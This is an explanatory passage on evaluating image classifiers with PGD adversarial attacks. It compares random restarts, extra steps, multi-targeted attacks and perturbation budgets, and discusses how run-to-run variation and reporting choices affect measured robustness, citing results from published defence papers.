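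Extra steps also bring diminishing returns. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) attacked the MNIST network that Mądry's group had released. With one start, going from 100 to 500 steps lowered accuracy only from 92.52% to 91.91%. In the original experiment by Mądry's group, twenty 40-step runs had lowered it to 90.4%, using 800 gradients. The two experiments don't match exactly, since Chiang's 100-step figure is 0.7 points higher than Mądry's, but they suggest that once a run is reasonably long, new starts help the attack more than extra steps.

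On the released CIFAR-10 network, extra steps still lowered accuracy more per gradient than extra starts did. Chiang and colleagues measured 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD with one start, 45.29% with 100 steps and 45.21% with ten starts of 20 steps each. The ten starts used twice as many gradients as the 100-step run but lowered accuracy by only another 0.08 points, or eight images in a test set of 10,000.

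Another CIFAR-10 network shows the opposite pattern. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on small ImageNet images before tuning it on CIFAR-10. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. But when Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts, accuracy fell to 52.9%.

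That evaluation needed up to 100,000 gradients per image, and Mosbach used only 1,000 test images. With that few images, chance can shift measured accuracy by about three points in either direction, so some of the 4.3-point drop may come from the choice of images. The network was still 7.1 points more accurate than the earlier adversarially trained network, whose 45.8% accuracy was measured under a much weaker attack.

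Mądry and colleagues had some reason to expect only modest gains from restarts. For several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, although the solutions lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions. Restarts can still help when an image's cluster of losses spans the boundary between success and failure, because some starts will succeed where others fail. This may be why twenty starts lowered accuracy on their own network, but only by 2.8 points.

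### When restarts expose a false defence

The losses don't always cluster. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested three defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of paired ordinary images, logit squeezing penalises large logits, and adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and its adversarial version.

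They first used common MNIST settings, with 40 steps of 0.01 and one start. Then they searched for better settings and chose 200 steps of about 0.2. Finally, they ran the improved attack from 10,000 random starts. All the attacks were untargeted and had a budget of 0.3, and each figure is the accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| MNIST network | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
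|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, the better settings removed 31.6 points of apparent robustness and the restarts removed another 34. Neither change alone would have shown the defence's full weakness. For adversarial training, the two changes together removed only 7.2 points. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 runs have a 95% chance of finding an adversarial image even if each run has only a 0.03% chance of success.

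Plots of the loss around test images showed why the starting point mattered so much. The logit penalties had produced surfaces with many peaks, and an untargeted attack can get stuck on a low one. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses from 10,000 starts on single images. For some images, only a good starting point led to a high loss. With ten classes, a loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and some other class must have a higher one.

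Restarts and better settings can also change which defence looks best. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the logit-squeezing network had 27.0% accuracy under the weak attack, compared with 16.0% for an adversarially trained network. Under the strongest attack, with 400 steps and 100 starts, the logit-squeezing network's accuracy fell to 1.7%, below the adversarially trained network's 6.7%.

The same thing happened with targeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. Using random target classes, Mosbach and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a published adversarial-logit-pairing network from 31.8% to 10.0% with more and larger steps, and then to 3.6% with 100 starts. The same changes reduced the accuracy of a network with adversarial training alone from 25.5% to 19.5% and then to 16.3%. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the networks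 predicted the target class.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) found no such reversal. It studied image networks that subtract one attention map from another to filter out irrelevant parts of a picture. Attention maps determine how much each part of an image influences the processing of the others. To check their finding that these networks were easier to attack than standard ones at small budgets, the researchers repeated their untargeted PGD attacks with three random starts per image. Success rates rose on all four datasets, but the comparison between the two designs came out the same way. Three starts are far fewer than Mosbach's 10,000, but they show that the original finding didn't depend on a single unlucky start.

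### New starts or new target classes?

An untargeted attack may move toward the same wrong class from most starting points and miss another class that would have been easier to reach. *Multi-targeted* attacks avoid this by running a separate targeted attack for each wrong class. Despite the name, their success rate is untargeted, because the attack counts as successful if any of those runs makes the network misclassify the input.

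*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) used this method to reduce the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 88.36% and the CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%. The strongest PGD attack in Mądry's MNIST table had left the network at 89.3%, and Chiang's ten restarts had left the CIFAR-10 network at 45.21%. The paper also reported that its attack often needed fewer steps than other versions of PGD.

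Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, compared untargeted and multi-targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks. Both attacks used a margin loss, 200 steps, 20 random starts and a budget of 8/255. One network had ordinary adversarial training, one was trained with TRADES (a variant that balances robustness against accuracy on unaltered images), and one was trained with a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image.

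| Training method | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Straight-line penalty | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training looked best under the untargeted attack, which used 20 starts, and worst under the multi-targeted attack, which used 20 starts for each of the nine wrong classes. Twenty untargeted starts were evidently not enough to explore all the wrong classes. But the comparison favours the multi-targeted attack, which used about nine times as many gradients. Qin and colleagues didn't test whether 180 untargeted starts would have done as well.

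The extra computation grows with the number of classes. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues left out the multi-targeted attack because looping over 1,000 labels could take several days even on 50 GPUs. The targeted version of Croce and Hein's FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, reduces the computation by trying only the most likely wrong classes. Its first run targets the most likely one, and each restart targets the next most likely. As in the multi-targeted attack, any error counts as a success.

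FAB is one of the four parts of AutoAttack, a widely used test of robustness that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Takahashi and colleagues list the others as two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran targeted FAB on the top ten classes in their evaluation of more than 50 defended networks. It almost always did better than ordinary FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always did worse on MNIST. So tests of untargeted robustness on colour photographs should use at least some of their runs to try new target classes.

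An attacker who needs one particular class can't use this trick and has to vary something else.

### Other ways to vary the runs

Uniform random starts can be far apart in pixel space but have nearly the same logits, because the effects of random shifts mostly cancel in the network's scores. In 2020, Yusuke Tashiro, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon proposed *output-diversified* starts, which are meant to spread out the logits instead. Before each run, the attacker draws a random weight for every logit and takes a few gradient steps that increase the weighted sum. One start may raise the logits for "cat" and "truck", for example, while the next raises "ship" and lowers "dog". PGD then continues from there with its usual loss. This adds a few gradient computations to each run, and it also works for targeted attacks because the target class doesn't change.

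FAB instead starts its first run at the original image. Later runs start at random points whose distance from the original is half the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, or half the budget if no run has succeeded. The first run can use the gradient at the original image if it is a good one, and the later runs give the attack more chances if it isn't.

An attack can also use randomness during the run. In WITCHcraft, Chiang and colleagues draw a new step size for every pixel value at every step, anywhere from zero to twice the usual size, which makes the attack less likely to get stuck in a cycle. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 47.04% with ordinary PGD to 45.92% with random step sizes, with no extra computation. With 100 steps the difference almost vanished (45.29% against 45.20%), but on MNIST a difference remained after 500 steps (91.91%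 against 91.00%). These tests were untargeted, and WITCHcraft still used a random start, so they show the benefit of adding random step sizes to a random start, not of replacing it.

An attacker can improve PGD without randomness. The attack in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) starts at the original image and changes the loss partway through the run. Compared with single-loss attacks, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points, and combining cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio lowered it by 1.39 points. An attack that has stalled under one loss may still make progress under another without restarting.

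### When one start is enough

One start is usually enough against a network with no defence. In Mosbach's experiments, a single run with the default settings reduced the accuracy of undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 3.9% with ten steps and to 0.4% with 400 larger steps. Accuracy stayed at 0.4% with 100 starts instead of one. These figures don't show how often the network predicted the target class, so an attacker who needs that class would need to check for it before stopping.

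One start per image is also enough during adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a training batch, because each image is used many times during training and gets a new random start each time.

Restarts matter most when someone wants to claim that a network is robust. One successful run proves that an adversarial image exists, but a failed run shows only that one path didn't lead to one. Someone testing a defence should therefore keep adding starts until the accuracy stops falling, and should also try longer runs and other losses. More starts can change a result that more steps barely change, as happened with the pre-trained CIFAR-10 network.

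## Why does the same attack produce a different image each time?

PGD chooses only its starting point at random. Every later step depends only on the current image, the network's weights and the attack's settings, so two runs from the same start should produce the same image. Runs from different starts usually produce different images because the loss has many separate optima within the budget. An optimum is an image that no small allowed change would improve, and each run stops at the one its path leads to.

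### Many solutions with nearly the same loss

Mądry and colleagues explored these optima by running the attack from 100,000 random starts per image on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew the starts uniformly from the L∞ budget and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They attacked both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

The final losses for each image were close together on both networks, although they were much lower on the adversarially trained one. In plots of 20 runs per image, the loss also rose at a similar rate each time and levelled off after a few steps.

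The images themselves were very different. The L2 distance between two solutions was close to that expected between two random points in the budget, and the angle between them was close to 90°. Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line joining pairs of solutions. It was highest at the two ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, so the images halfway between two solutions are less adversarial than either, though their loss was still considerably higher than at a random point.

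Getting similar results from 100,000 random starts doesn't rule out a much better solution that almost no start can reach. If one start in a million led to such a solution, 100,000 starts would have about a 10% chance of finding it. Mądry and colleagues accept that such isolated optima may exist.

The experiment was untargeted, meaning each run raised the loss for the correct class. Two solutions for the same image may therefore have ended in different wrong classes, which could account for some of the distance between them. Targeted runs, which all aim at one class, probably also have many separate optima because the network is just as non-linear, but the experiment doesn't show how far apart these optima are or how tightly their losses cluster.

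### How far apart are two random points?

Suppose two starting points are drawn independently. For one pixel value, each draw lies between −ε and ε and has a variance of ε²/3, so the squared difference between the two draws averages 2ε²/3. Adding this up over d pixel values and taking the square root gives

expected distance ≈ ε√(2d/3)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. With a budget of 8/255, the expected distance between two random starts is 8/255 × √2,048, or about 1.42. About 95% of random pairs are between 1.39 and 1.45 apart, because the differences average out over thousands of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the expected distance is about 9.9. Clipping to valid pixel values, which these figures ignore, makes the actual distances slightly smaller.

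PGD often pushes pixel values to the limits of the budget, which would put its solutions further apart than random points. If every pixel value in two CIFAR-10 solutions ended independently at its upper or lower limit, half the values would differ by 2ε and the distance between the solutions would be ε√(2d), or about 2.46. Mądry and colleagues describe the distances only in words, so it isn't clear how close they were to 1.42.

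Two perturbations nearly at right angles can both fool the same network, as the weighted sum from the first section shows. Suppose each perturbation moves 60% of the 3,072 pixel values in the direction that helps the attack and 40% in the direction that hurts it, all by the full ε. The net effect is 20% of the maximum, which is about eleven times the typical effect of random shifts. With so many pixel values, a great many different perturbations can reach that 60%. If two of them have their helpful pixels in independently chosen places, they agree on only 52% of pixel values and the angle between them is about 88°.

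Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. The weighted sum doesn't explain these, and a single gradient step would never have produced them.

### What else can change between runs

Runs can differ even with the same starting point. *Adversarial Example Soups* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists GPU arithmetic, changes in software libraries, and random operations inside the attack as common causes.

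Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and for some operations the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues repeated one calculation 1,000 times for a simple linear classifier with 1,000 inputs. The exact answer was zero, but the results ranged from about −0.9 to 0.9 billionths. Errors that small change the predicted class only for inputs almost exactly on the boundary between two classes.

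PGD can magnify small rounding differences because it keeps only the sign of each slope. If rounding makes a tiny slope positive in one run and negative in the next, the pixel moves by α in opposite directions. With steps of 2/255, the two images then differ by 4/255 at that pixel, and the next gradients are computed from different images. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes how rounding errors accumulate in iterative algorithms generally. I-FGSM can therefore give different images on two runs, even though it has no random start.

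Some attacks make random choices at every step. DIM, a version of I-FGSM designed to transfer to other models, randomly resizes the image before computing some of its gradients. In Yang's experiments, it had a 50% chance of doing so at each step.

A script that picks a random target class for each run changes the objective the attack optimizes, as well as the path it takes. To measure the effect of the starting point, the targets need to stay the same across runs.

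**Randomised models.** Some defences add random noise to every image they receive, so the same image may fool the model on one attempt and not on the next. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that an attacker can keep submitting the same image until the model gets it wrong. If the model classifies the image correctly with probability p each time, the probability that it classifies all N attempts correctly is pᴺ. For p = 0.95 and 20 attempts, this is about 36%. Keeping the noise fixed removes this weakness, because the same image then always gets the same answer.

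Random noise also makes an attack harder to run. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images). Under Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single fixed pattern. With a fixed pattern, the attack can compute its gradient for the exact noise the defence will use. The 88% may therefore overstate the model's robustness.

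The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several draws of the noise, which is called expectation over transformation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) used it with five draws per gradient and five restarts to test a randomised CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, excludes randomised ones. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that averaging isn't always enough, and that "robust accuracy" means something different when the prediction for a single image can change.

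### Success rates vary much less than images

Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four defended models. A seed is the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. The table also includes two tests of Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, on Mądry's adversarially trained MNIST network.

| Attack and norm | Dataset | Seeds | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
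|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 62.82% | 0.016 |
| AutoAttack, L2 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 78.80% | 0.000 |
| AutoAttack, L∞ | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 28.84% | 0.018 |
| AutoAttack, L∞ | ImageNet | 4 | 25.31% | 0.010 |
| Square Attack, L∞ | MNIST | 10 | 87.0% | 0.1 |
| Square Attack, L2 | MNIST | 10 | 16.0% | 1.4 |

On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.016 points is fewer than two images. Ten images on which the attack had an even chance of succeeding would cause that much variation, so the outcome for nearly all the others must have been the same every time. AutoAttack is especially stable because it runs several attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous one, so bad luck in one attack matters less. A single run of PGD is likely to vary more. The L2 result for Square Attack, which used one run on 1,000 images, varied by 1.4 points.

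Transfer rates vary more than AutoAttack's results, but only a little. Yang and colleagues ran untargeted I-FGSM with momentum ten times on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an ordinary Inception v3 as the surrogate. Each attack took ten steps with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. Depending on the run, between 25.8% and 27.9% of the images fooled an adversarially trained Inception v3, with a standard deviation of 0.62 percentage points. If every image had had the same 27% chance of success in each run, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4 points. The smaller figure suggests that mostly the same photographs succeeded each time.

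Even this small variation can mislead someone tuning an attack. Yang and colleagues also tried ten values of the momentum setting, from 0.91 to 1.00, with one run for each. Success on the same victim ranged from 26.3% to 28.1%, a slightly narrower range than for ten runs with identical settings, so the top-scoring value could easily have come out ahead by chance.

Changing the seed used to *train* a model can have a far larger effect. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared the certified robustness of models trained with ten seeds. An image counts as certified only if a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst models were 83% apart. Certified robustness isn't the same as resistance to PGD, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table.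 But researchers who report results "over three seeds" need to say whether they retrained the model or only repeated the attack.

### Do repeated runs share one basin?

Yang and colleagues seem to disagree with Mądry and colleagues about where repeated runs end up. They argue that the images from their runs very likely lie in the same "error basin", a single connected region of high loss, because the runs had similar success rates and similar losses. But similar losses can't show that two solutions share a basin, since the solutions Mądry and colleagues found also had similar losses, and the loss dipped between them.

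Yang's measurements of image quality are more informative. The researchers averaged the ten images from repeated runs, pixel by pixel, and measured the result's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR goes up by 10 decibels when the squared length of the perturbation falls to a tenth. If m perturbations have equal length and c is the average cosine of the angle between them, then

squared length of the average ÷ squared length of one = 1/m + (1 − 1/m)c

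Averaging ten perturbations raised PSNR by 0.9 decibels with momentum I-FGSM and by 5.2 decibels with DIM. PSNR would not change if the perturbations were identical, and it would rise by 10 decibels if they were all at right angles to each other. The measured increases therefore imply a typical angle between perturbations of roughly 38° for momentum I-FGSM and about 77° for DIM. These angles are estimates because the published PSNR values are averages over many images.

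The momentum runs were much closer together than Mądry's solutions, as expected, since they all began at the original image and not at random points in the budget. They still differed, even though Momentum I-FGSM has no random operations of its own, so differences in arithmetic or software probably produced the 38°. DIM also starts at the original image, but its random resizing spread the runs almost as widely as random starts did in Mądry's experiment.

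Averaging the ten images also made them transfer better. Over ten victim models, the mean untargeted success rate rose from 18.3% to 21.4% for momentum I-FGSM and from 25.7% to 36.9% for DIM. The gain was larger for DIM, whose runs differed more. Yang and colleagues suggest that averaging cancels pixel changes that are unstable from run to run. The remaining changes are common to all the runs and may depend less on the particular surrogate. Averaging needs ten times as many gradients, and it didn't always help. One exception was the PGN attack on a Swin Transformer, a network designed very differently from the surrogate. Averaging reduced its success rate from 62.3% to 58.2%.

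These results are consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding of separate optima. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss on the network under attack, where the midpoint between two solutions was less adversarial than either solution but much more adversarial than a random point. Yang and colleagues measured success on other networks, and an averaged image can transfer better to those even if it is weaker on the surrogate. To show that their runs share a basin, Yang and colleagues would need to measure the surrogate's loss along the lines between the final images, as Mądry and colleagues did.

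Averaging also hasn't been tested on PGD runs from random starts, where it may not work as well. The average of ten equally long perturbations at right angles to each other is only 32% as long as each one, so the attacker might have to scale it back up to use the full budget. Yang's attacks were all untargeted, so they don't show whether an averaged image would still be classified as the attacker's chosen class.

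### What to fix and what to report

To reproduce an attack, a researcher needs the seed, but the seed may not be enough. It fixes the sequence of random numbers, but a different batch size or image order can assign them differently and give every image a new starting point. Library versions matter too. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed the ordinary accuracy of the same ImageNet model by up to 0.16%, or eight images in 5,000. They suspected small differences in how the versions resized images, and fixed the versions in their benchmark. PyTorch also has deterministic settings, which replace some operations whose results depend on the order of additions. For targeted attacks, researchers should also save the list of target classes, though the safest record is the adversarial images themselves.

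Researchers who report a success rate should also state the number of starts and how they combined the results. Suppose an attacker runs PGD three times on 100 correctly classified images. All three runs succeed on the same 55 images, each run also succeeds on five that the other two miss, and every run fails on the remaining 30. Each run then has a success rate of 60%, but the rate is 70% if an image counts as a success when at least one run succeeds.

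| How the three runs are combined | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over runs | 60% | 40% |
| Best single run for the attacker | 60% | 40% |
| Worst case per image | 70% | 30% |

The mean over runs estimates what one attempt will achieve, and it should be reported with a standard deviation. Restarts are usually scored by the worst case per image, which counts an attack as successful if any run succeeds. This is the better test of a defence. Reporting the best of several runs as typical exaggerates the attack. For Yang's ten transfer runs, it would have turned an average of 27.1% into 27.9%.

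Recent papers handle this variation in different ways. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) repeated its attack with seeds 0, 1 and 2 and reported the mean and standard deviation alongside its main results. Takahashi and colleagues averaged several runs for their main results and added the test with three starts per image as a check. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which attacked software agents navigating a grid rather than image classifiers, kept single-start figures for comparison with earlier work and also reported the agents' lowest success rate in any of five restarts. Using the lowest rate from any whole run is less strict than using the worst result for each attempt separately, as the second and third rows of the table show.

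More restarts can also make a worst-case figure more repeatable. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), which introduced output-diversified starts, used up to 3,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, and its confidence intervals narrowed as the number grew. If each run has a 30% chance of success on an image, the result is unpredictable with one start, but at least one of twenty starts will almost certainly succeed. For harder images, more restarts can make the result less predictable. If each run has a 3% chance, one start nearly always fails, but at least one of twenty succeeds about 46% of the time.

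*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study from August 2026, shows why one paper may need both single-run and worst-case figures. It attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale clothing pictures. To follow how an attack develops, it recorded one run per image on 3,000 correctly classified images, with randomness only in the starting point, because mixing several runs would have obscured the attack's path. To measure robust accuracy, it used three random starts on all 10,000 test images and took the worst result for each image. Robust accuracy was 68.24% for a network trained and tested with a budget of 0.2.

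An image that survives all 20 steps in the study's recorded runs may therefore still count as broken in its accuracy table, because another start succeeded. The study describes both procedures, which explains why the two sets of results may differ. It repeated its experiments with three seeds, but its accuracy table gives one figure per network and no standard deviation, so it doesn't show how much retraining a network would change the result.

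## How large a budget does a chosen class require?

To succeed, a targeted attack must raise the chosen class's logit above every other logit, so the budget it needs depends on all the classes, not just the correct one. For a linear model, a short calculation gives the exact budget. For a deep network, researchers have to estimate the budget by running attacks, and a weak attack makes the estimate too high.

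### The bound for a linear model

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the difference between two logits is a weighted sum too. Let wᵢ be the weight of pixel value i for the target t minus its weight for the correct class y. If the attack changes each pixel value by δᵢ, the difference zₜ − z_y changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an L∞ budget no pixel value moves by more than ε, so no term can add more than ε|wᵢ|. The total change is therefore at most

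ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The attack reaches this maximum by moving every pixel value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If t starts a distance g behind y, it can overtake y only if

ε > g / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The sum in the denominator has one term per pixel value, so tiny changes can together close a large gap. If the correct class's logit for an ImageNet photograph exceeds the target's by 10, the correct class is about 22,000 times as probable. With 150,528 pixel values, a budget of 1/255 closes that gap if the weights average only 0.017 in absolute value.

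### Three classes and four pixels

A targeted attack fails if the target class outscores the correct class but a third class scores higher still. As an example, we use a linear classifier with four input pixels and three classes: the correct class y, the target t and another wrong class u. We assume that no pixel is close enough to black or white for clipping to matter.

| Class | Starts behind y by | Weights relative to y | Sum of absolute weights | Overtakes y if ε exceeds |
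|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.3 | (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5) | 5 | 0.06 |
| u | 0.1 | (1, −2, 0, −1) | 4 | 0.025 |

An untargeted attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.025, because u can then overtake y. A targeted attack has to raise t above both y and u. The score for t starts 0.2 below the score for u, and the difference between their weight rows is (1, 1, 0.5, −0.5), whose absolute values sum to 3. Overtaking u alone therefore requires ε above 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067.

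A budget of 0.067 still doesn't produce t, because the second pixel has opposite effects on the two comparisons. Darkening it helps t against y, while brightening it helps t against u. The other three pixels cause no such conflict, so the attack moves them by the full ε (up, up and down). If the second pixel moves by sε, where s lies between −1 and 1, the two conditions are

t beats y: ε(4 − s) > 0.3

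t beats u: ε(2 + s) > 0.2

The smallest budget that satisfies both conditions comes from s = 0.4, where each reduces to ε > 0.083. Reaching the chosen class, t, therefore takes more than three times the budget needed to cause any error at all. At ε = 0.05, an attacker can make the model predict u but not t, regardless of the number of steps or restarts.

In the best image, the second pixel changes by only two-fifths of the budget, which a single sign step can't achieve. FGSM with the margin loss would compare t with y, the strongest rival at the start, and darken the second pixel by the full ε. The target would then gain only ε on u, so the attack would need a budget above 0.2. At any budget between 0.025 and 0.2, the classifier would output u. PGD with short steps does much better because the gradient changes once u becomes the strongest rival, and the second pixel then starts to brighten.

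In a deep network, the formula's weights change as the image changes, so the formula gives only a local estimate. For any network, though, the smallest budget that reaches a chosen wrong class is at least as large as the smallest budget that causes any error, because reaching the chosen class is itself an error. On ImageNet, the target class must outscore 999 other classes instead of two.

### The usual budgets

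Most experiments use one of a few fixed budgets instead of looking for the smallest one that works. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their networks at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and later work kept both figures. The two conventional ImageNet budgets are 16/255, used in early defence papers, and 4/255, used in the RobustBench ranking. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists 16/255 as the intended budget of three ImageNet defences, including the one by Tramèr and colleagues.

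| Setting | L∞ budget | Share of the pixel range | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 30% | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3.1% | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
| ImageNet, tests of robust models | 4/255 | 1.6% | RobustBench; its oldest ImageNet model dates from 2019 |
| ImageNet, transfer studies | 16/255 | 6.3% | Defence papers of 2017 and 2018, including Tramèr and colleagues (as 16/256) |

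The MNIST budget can be so large because most pixels are fully black or white. A change of 0.3 leaves a black pixel at or below 0.3 and a white one at or above 0.7, so a network that rounds every pixel to black or white would undo the attack. Photographs have many intermediate values, and rounding them would destroy much of the picture.

An L∞ budget stops being a meaningful test at 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than that can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. They were discussing an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, which was possible only because the attack was weak. For a targeted attack, the corresponding limit is 1, which allows the attacker to substitute a real photograph of the target class.

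The usual L2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Spread evenly over an image's pixel values, either budget changes each value by about 2/255.

### How success rises with the budget

A success-against-budget curve shows the share of images on which an attack succeeds at each budget ε. Dong and colleagues drew such curves for 16 models and 15 attacks. Their white-box attacks included I-FGSM, but they left out PGD because the two often perform similarly. The table gives their untargeted I-FGSM results for three CIFAR-10 networks. The median is the budget at which half the test images are misclassified.

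| Network | Median smallest budget | In pixel levels (of 255) | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 0.030 | 7.7 | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 0.037 | 9.4 | 56.8% |

Adversarial training raised the median required budget by a factor of about 15. For the ordinary network, the median is about half of one pixel level, which is smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store. An attacker who has to save the image would need a budget of at least 1/255. The conventional budget of 8/255 is many times larger than most of these images require.

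Small vision transformers are about as fragile. Takahashi and colleagues trained single-layer networks with their subtractive attention on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 1/255 without choosing a target. Success ranged from 41% to 85%, depending on how strongly the network initially subtracted its second attention map. Deeper networks resisted better at 1/255, but at 4/255 the attacks succeeded on most images at every depth.

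A larger budget doesn't always help a weak attack. FGSM needed a median budget of just 0.005 on the ordinary ResNet-56, yet at 8/255 the network still classified 21.6% of the images correctly, compared with none under I-FGSM. FGSM uses its whole budget in one step, so on some images it probably goes past the region where the network makes a mistake.

The ranking of networks by accuracy can also change with the budget. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than Mądry's adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15, so a test at one budget can't establish which is better in general.

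Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at budgets above and below the one used in training. Accuracy was the same or better at smaller budgets, but the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply when the budget went slightly above its training value of 0.3. A network that had learned to ignore changes of up to 0.3, for instance by rounding pixel values, would behave this way.

The MNIST network also kept "quite good accuracy" under L2 attacks of size 4.5, enough to switch 20 pixels from black to white. This resistance may have been partly due to a weak attack, since Square Attack reduced the same network's average accuracy to only 16.0% in L2 tests by Croce and colleagues.

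For their targeted curves, Dong and colleagues assigned each image one wrong class, chosen uniformly at random. They divided targeted successes by the total number of test images, but untargeted successes by the number of images the network originally classified correctly. A targeted curve can therefore start above zero. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.4% of all images would count as targeted successes before any perturbation.

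### The same budget with more steps

A curve of success rate against budget can depend heavily on the attack, as the history of adversarial logit pairing shows. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced this logit penalty and tested it on ImageNet with white-box targeted attacks at budgets of up to 16/255. The lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 0.7% for ordinary training.

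Those attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255, which is too few to cross the allowed interval at 16/255.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models that Kannan's group had released. Using the group's evaluation code, they first found that raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, with a random target for each image.

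At the same budget of 16/255, the network now classified 0.6% of the images correctly, put 98.6% in the target class and put the remaining 0.8% in another wrong class. An untargeted attack at this budget left 0.1% accuracy. On this network, then, 16/255 is enough to move almost any image into a randomly chosen class, and requiring a particular class lowers the attack's success rate only slightly.

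Plots showed that the defended network had a bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network around some images. The short attacks may have failed because PGD needed more steps on this surface. With more steps, PGD still reduced both networks' accuracy to roughly zero at a budget of 16/255.

Strictly, the 0.6% figure applies only to the released model, a residual network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. Kannan and colleagues had used an Inception v3 network for their ImageNet results. They accepted the new result but said in private correspondence that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Even so, ten steps were too few to support the original claim, and Mosbach and colleagues later found a similarly large drop in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet using longer attacks and restarts.

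### Random, least likely and nearest targets

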